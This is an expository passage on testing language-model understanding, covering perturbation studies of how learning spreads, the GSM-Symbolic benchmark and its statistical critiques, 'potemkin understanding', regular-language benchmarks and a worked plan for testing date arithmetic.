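Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, found that some kinds of learning do spread in an orderly way. They train a model for a few steps on one deliberately wrong example, then measure how much the same change carries over to other sentences. For example, they might train a model to write "glam" instead of "duck" in "A duck quacks", then check whether "glam" also becomes more likely in other sentences about the bird, or in sentences where "duck" is a verb. They measure the effect as the change in the odds of the new word against the old one. If "glam" rises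 from 0.1% to 1% while "duck" falls from 50% to 25%, the odds have risen twentyfold.

The ending "-er" has different meanings in "teacher" and "taller". Rozner and Shain trained models to drop the ending from one word in one sentence, for instance writing "tall" for "taller", and tested the effect on other words. In models already trained on text, the change spread mainly to words with the same kind of ending, so changing a comparative affected other comparatives more than nouns like "teacher". They scored this pattern on a scale where 1 means the effect is always larger within a group than between groups, and 0.5 means there is no difference. RoBERTa-large scored 0.89, compared with 0.52 for the same network before training. GPT-BERT, which was trained on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters, scored 0.74.

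If a network had learned every comparative separately, changing "taller" would have had no particular effect on "merrier". The result is therefore good evidence that these networks share something across comparatives, and the comparison with untrained networks makes it unlikely that the method itself creates the pattern. This evidence is stronger in one way than a successful probe, because it shows how learning changes the network's own behavior.

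This result doesn't show that the sharing is complete. The measure requires only a larger effect within a group than between groups, which a partly fractured network could also produce. The spread also depended on how the model splits words into tokens, which should not affect the grammar. The models are small and mostly old; RoBERTa, for instance, dates from 2019.

These results are compatible with those of Elhelo and colleagues if the amount of data matters, as Sheppard and colleagues suggest. Comparatives appear often in ordinary text, with thousands of different words, so a shared rule is useful. A model may see the location of one company's headquarters only a few times, always in similar wording. But the studies also used different models and methods, so the contrast between grammar and facts could have other causes.

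Storing a fact in several places may do no harm as long as the copies agree and the fact stays the same. Elhelo and colleagues cite research in which this redundancy made a model more robust to changes in its input. In their own experiment, switching off one set of components lowered accuracy, but reasoning recovered much of the loss, apparently because the others still worked.

Separate representations make it harder for a developer to correct or remove what a model has learned. Suppose a company has to make its model forget a person's home address, and trains it until it stops giving the address when asked directly. If the model stores facts separately for each task, it might still pick the address from a list, confirm it as true or reach it by reasoning, so the company would have to test all of these before concluding that the model had forgotten it.

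## Testing a model by changing what should not matter

Researchers can look for fracture by changing a detail of a problem that should not matter and checking whether the model still solves it. This test requires only the model's answers, while the fragmentation score requires its activations and the inductive bias probe requires further training.

The researcher picks the property she wants to test, such as the ability to solve school-level word problems. She then chooses a perturbation family and gives the model every problem in both original and changed form. If the changes preserve the correct answer, Freeborn's robustness condition requires the model to give the same answer to both forms.

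### Comparing answers case by case

Suppose a model solves 270 of 300 problems, but only 257 after a researcher changes the names in them. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 85.7%. If these were two unrelated sets of problems, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time, so she couldn't conclude much.

But the problems are the same, so she can compare the two answers to each one. Suppose 18 answers changed from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the names didn't matter, each of those 23 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

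Comparing answers case by case also reveals changes that cancel out. If 20 answers had changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed at 90%, although the names had affected 40 problems. Some models also answer differently when given the same question twice, so the researcher has to repeat some of the original problems and measure how often that happens.

### Failures that an average hides

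A single score can't distinguish a model that is slightly unreliable everywhere from one that fails in a particular place. A model that gets 99% of cases right over nine-tenths of a domain and 59% over the rest has an average of

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

A model that gets 95% right everywhere has the same average.

Random testing can miss a small regime. If a regime makes up 1% of cases, the chance that 200 random tests include none of them is 0.99^200, or 13%. When the tests do include some, there are usually only a few. If the model gets 59% of those cases right, there is a 44% chance that the 200 tests will show no error from that regime. Drawing all 200 cases from the regime itself is far more efficient, but the researcher first has to suspect that it exists.

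*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that most question-and-answer tests of language models lack error bars, so their published scores don't show this uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* adds that this formula tends to understate the uncertainty badly when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For a model that gets 100 out of 100 right, the formula gives zero, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 97% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

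### New names, numbers and clauses

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 language models. They also made longer versions, with one or two extra clauses that add to the calculation, and versions with a clause that seems relevant but isn't, such as the problem about Oliver's smaller kiwis.

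| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The models tested are all from 2024, so the scores are outdated, but the dispute about them shows how hard it is to interpret a test like this.

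The extra clauses are the weakest evidence, because they make the problems harder. A longer calculation gives errors more chances to compound, even if the model understands every clause.

The effect of new names and numbers is mostly small. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a blog-track post at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov questioned whether it was real. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions, so at 88% accuracy the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 88% to 82.1% could therefore be due to chance. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Taken together, the models provided weak evidence of a decline.

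Luck alone could explain why Gemma 2's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had also found such variation striking. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, its score would vary by about four points from set to set through luck, and Gemma 2's varied by three.

Some of the new problems may also have been harder. In one template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, while in the original problem there were 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. The difference for this one template is 4.5 points, compared with an overall drop of 5.9 points.

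Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in eight. They confirmed that the numbers in the new problems tended to be larger. When they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also tried four other ways of phrasing the prompt and its worked examples. In five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of the four phrasings.

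The effect seems to have different causes in the remaining models. In Phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote a program instead of doing the calculations itself, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. In a small Gemma model, it disappeared when the model first had to list the quantities it was given, which suggests that the model had been losing track of them. Długosz and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses because they did not examine the models' internals.

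Larger numbers probably don't explain the whole drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2's answers were correct for the original problems and 98.3% for the new ones. If a typical solution has four equations, this difference would lower the share of solutions without an arithmetic mistake by just over two points, but the model's score fell by eight. Długosz and colleagues also found that larger numbers had little effect on a closely related Gemma model.

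Nor does the lack of a significant result show that a drop is zero. With one original version of each problem, a real drop of five points would often go undetected. Generating more versions doesn't help much, because the 100 original answers remain the limit. The versions of one problem also resemble each other. If results on two versions of the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then n problems in groups of m are worth about

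n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 new problems are worth only 196.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. The critics treat every answer as a random draw with the same chance of success. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understands a problem should still solve it when the names in it change, and that Gemma 2 did not do so reliably. This is a good argument for comparing answers case by case. But perfect consistency is a strict standard, and the failures don't show that the new names caused them. To show that, researchers would have to find that answers change more often after new names than after a trivial edit, such as an added blank line.

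### When an irrelevant clause might be relevant

The statistical objections don't apply to the results with irrelevant clauses. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse when these clauses were added, and considered this the study's most interesting result. The dispute here is about whether the clauses were really irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all of these problems, the post reports a drop in accuracy almost as large as the original one. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable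 from zero.

One approved clause described a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. A rejected clause gave the previous month's sale price of €12, which might make a reader wonder which price to use. The post argues that the models behaved reasonably, because people usually mention a number for a reason.

With 117 problems, a two-point drop means two or three more wrong answers, so the test could easily miss a small effect. But Opus also judged the clauses and approved about three times as many, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. A more serious concern is that a clause one language model classifies as obviously irrelevant may also be easy for another to ignore, so the filter could have removed difficult clauses along with ambiguous ones. Having people solve the problems would be a better check.

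Ambiguity also can't explain all of the original result. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have shown the models how to handle such clauses, but Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

In these small samples, the gap has closed for clauses that pass the audit, but it persists when the ambiguous ones are included. GPT-4o, which Apple tested in 2024, also had no detectable drop on the audited problems, so newer models can't be credited with closing the gap. The post only compares problems with and without an extra clause, so it doesn't show whether new names and numbers still lower the scores of 2026 models.

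### Explaining a concept and applying it

A tester can change the task while keeping the concept the same by asking a model to define a concept and then to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that people who can define a concept can normally use it, and that this is why exams work. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so a few good questions can expose the mistake.

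They express this with functions. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set S of questions that no person would answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after villages that were supposedly only façades, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

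An exam that works for people can therefore mislead when the test-taker is a model that makes mistakes no person would make.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and took a correct definition as the sign that a model appeared to understand a concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. For tasks with two possible answers, they doubled this failure rate so that random guessing would score 1.

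| Task | Reported rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge the model's own earlier example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade the model's own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

The failures are still substantial without the doubling, but they don't all show that a model can't apply a concept, because some tasks would be hard for people too. In one psychology task, a model had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third. The researchers compared models with people only informally, by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. To compare them properly, they would need to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

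People also learn definitions without being able to use them. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection, so they tried adding correctly classified examples to the keystone and then checked whether a model got ten more right. This brought only modest gains, but the requirement was strict, since a model that classified 90% of examples correctly would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

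The last measure in the table is a lower bound on how often models are inconsistent, but not necessarily on how often they misunderstand something. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write related questions, answer them and grade its answers, and they counted a failure when the grade was not the expected one. In one case, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The researchers treat the figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But the model could also have lost count of the generations or written an ambiguous question.

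The two self-checks also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had the highest inconsistency rates when judging their own examples but were among the three lowest when grading their own answers. Gemini 2.0 was close to the best on the first check but was the worst on the second. If both checks measured the same general incoherence, the rankings should be more alike. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results don't show how large the gap is in 2026.

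*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes a similar gap in arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both ranked 9.11 above 9.9, although both could produce a perfect explanation of how to compare decimals. Zhang blames the transformer's design, arguing that the layers that process each token can only approximate exact operations, and that learning to predict text doesn't connect the description of a procedure with carrying it out.

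The claim about exact operations is too strong, at least for a limited range of numbers, because plain layered networks have learned modular addition well enough to get every test answer right. The mistake in the decimal example may also depend on how the number is written rather than on whether the model is explaining or calculating. When Claude illustrated the procedure correctly, it compared 9.90 with 9.11, so both numbers had two digits after the point. A researcher could test this with many pairs of decimals, written with and without the extra zero, in both kinds of question.

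Zhang's argument is about models that have no tools and no way to reason in steps, so a gap in the network alone may not be a gap in the system people use. These examples also come from models of 2024 and 2025.

### Strings just inside and outside a rule

Unlike word problems and poems, artificial languages leave no room for argument about the right answer. A *regular language* is a set of strings that a device with a fixed number of states can recognize, like the bus ticket with two rides. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 1,800 such languages, with some test strings close to the line between valid and invalid.

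Suppose a string of 20 letters, each a or b, is valid if it never has two b's in a row. Valid strings tend to have fewer b's than invalid ones, so a network might learn to accept any string with at most seven b's. On a test with equal numbers of randomly chosen valid and invalid strings, this shortcut would be right about 90% of the time.

Moving one b next to another in a valid string, as in changing "ababa" to "abbaa", makes the string invalid without changing the number of b's. The shortcut gives both strings the same answer, so it gets exactly one string in each such pair right. Random strings rarely test the rule this closely.

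A good test includes both changes that should not affect the answer, such as the changes of names in GSM-Symbolic, and changes that should reverse it, such as moving the b in these pairs.

With an artificial language, a researcher can generate as many new strings as she likes and know every correct answer. But a network trained on one small language may behave very differently from a large model trained on ordinary text. *MLRegTest* also dates from 2023, so its original results can't show how a 2026 model would do. A researcher testing such a model would have to decide whether to state the rule in the prompt or make the model infer it from examples, because the two test different abilities.

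### Other explanations for a failed test

When a model does worse after a change that shouldn't matter, fractured understanding is one of several possible explanations. Researchers can test each of the others with a control.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Some changed problems are wrong or ambiguous | Compute the answers with a program, and have people solve both versions before anyone sees the model's results |
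| The change made the problems harder | Match the size of the numbers and the number of steps in both versions |
| The model misunderstood the format | Test both versions with several prompts |
| The model ran out of room | Record which answers hit the output limit, and run those again with a higher one |
| The model had already seen the originals | Write new originals in the same way, and compare them with changed versions of themselves |

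If a model has memorized published problems, its score on them is inflated, and the drop on new versions measures by how much. The drop is then evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show that the model handles the new problems in a fragmented way. The model might solve all of them by one method that works 80% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as a possible cause of the drop.

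The format control can also give a misleading result. If a drop disappears with a different prompt, the model has the ability but still depends on wording that shouldn't matter. Changing the prompt may solve the problem for a developer who can choose it, but the model still fails the robustness condition if the original prompt was clear.

### A sequence of tests for date arithmetic

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can add a given number of days to a date. A researcher can start by listing the cases where the calculation changes and the shortcuts that would fail in them. These examples all add ten days.

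| Start date | Right answer | Shortcut that fails | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2027 | 5 May 2027 | Every month has 31 days | 4 May 2027 |
| 25 May 2027 | 4 June 2027 | Every month has 30 days | 5 June 2027 |
| 20 February 2028 | 1 March 2028 | February always has 28 days | 2 March 2028 |
| 20 February 2100 | 2 March 2100 | Every fourth year is a leap year | 1 March 2100 |
| 25 December 2027 | 4 January 2028 | The year stays the same | 4 January 2027 |

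The case of 2100 is easy to miss. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 2100 will not be. The simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year works for all dates from March 1900 to February 2100. If the researcher picked start dates at random from 2001 to 2100, only 10 of the 36,524 possible dates would reveal the error, and 200 random tests would miss all 10 about 95% of the time.

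She could then proceed as follows:

1. *Define the task.* She decides whether the model may write out its working or run a program, since these are different systems. She also specifies the calendar and writes a short program to compute the right answers.
2. *Test each regime separately.* She generates 300 new questions for each row of the table, and another 300 that stay within one month. A separate score for each group keeps a weak one from disappearing in the average.
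3. *Repeat some questions unchanged.* This measures how often the answer varies anyway.
4. *Change what shouldn't matter.* She writes "5 May 2027" as "2027-05-05", turns the question into a story about a library book, or mentions how many pages the book has. She avoids "05/06/2027", which means May in some countries and June in others. Moving the start date forward by 400 years should change only the year, because the calendar then repeats.
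5. *Change the answer by a known amount.* Starting a day later should give an answer a day later, and adding four days and then six should be the same as adding ten.
6. *Ask for the rule.* If the model can state the rule for leap years but gets 2100 wrong, she puts the rule in the prompt. If this corrects the answer, the model could apply the rule but hadn't done so without the reminder.
7. *Check any failure.* She applies the controls for the rival explanations, then repeats the test with new questions. If she makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one.

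The fifth step can't replace the second. A model that gives every month 30 days has a consistent but wrong calendar, so it passes both checks in the fifth step.

Suppose the model answers all 300 questions correctly in every group. Its error rate in any one group could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The result also covers only the regimes and changes that the researcher thought of, so it doesn't show how the model would handle business days, or historical dates from before a country adopted the modern calendar.

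Passing the test also can't show that the model's understanding is unified. A program with twelve unconnected rules, one for each month, would give the same answers as a program with one rule and a table of month lengths. The researcher could look for a difference by asking the model to suppose that April has 31 days. If the model uses one rule and a table, changing one entry would correct every interval that crosses the end of April, whether it begins in April or in January. If it uses separate rules, it might correct some of these intervals and not others. But a model that got them all right might have worked out a new method from the prompt, so she still wouldn't know how it answers ordinary questions about dates.
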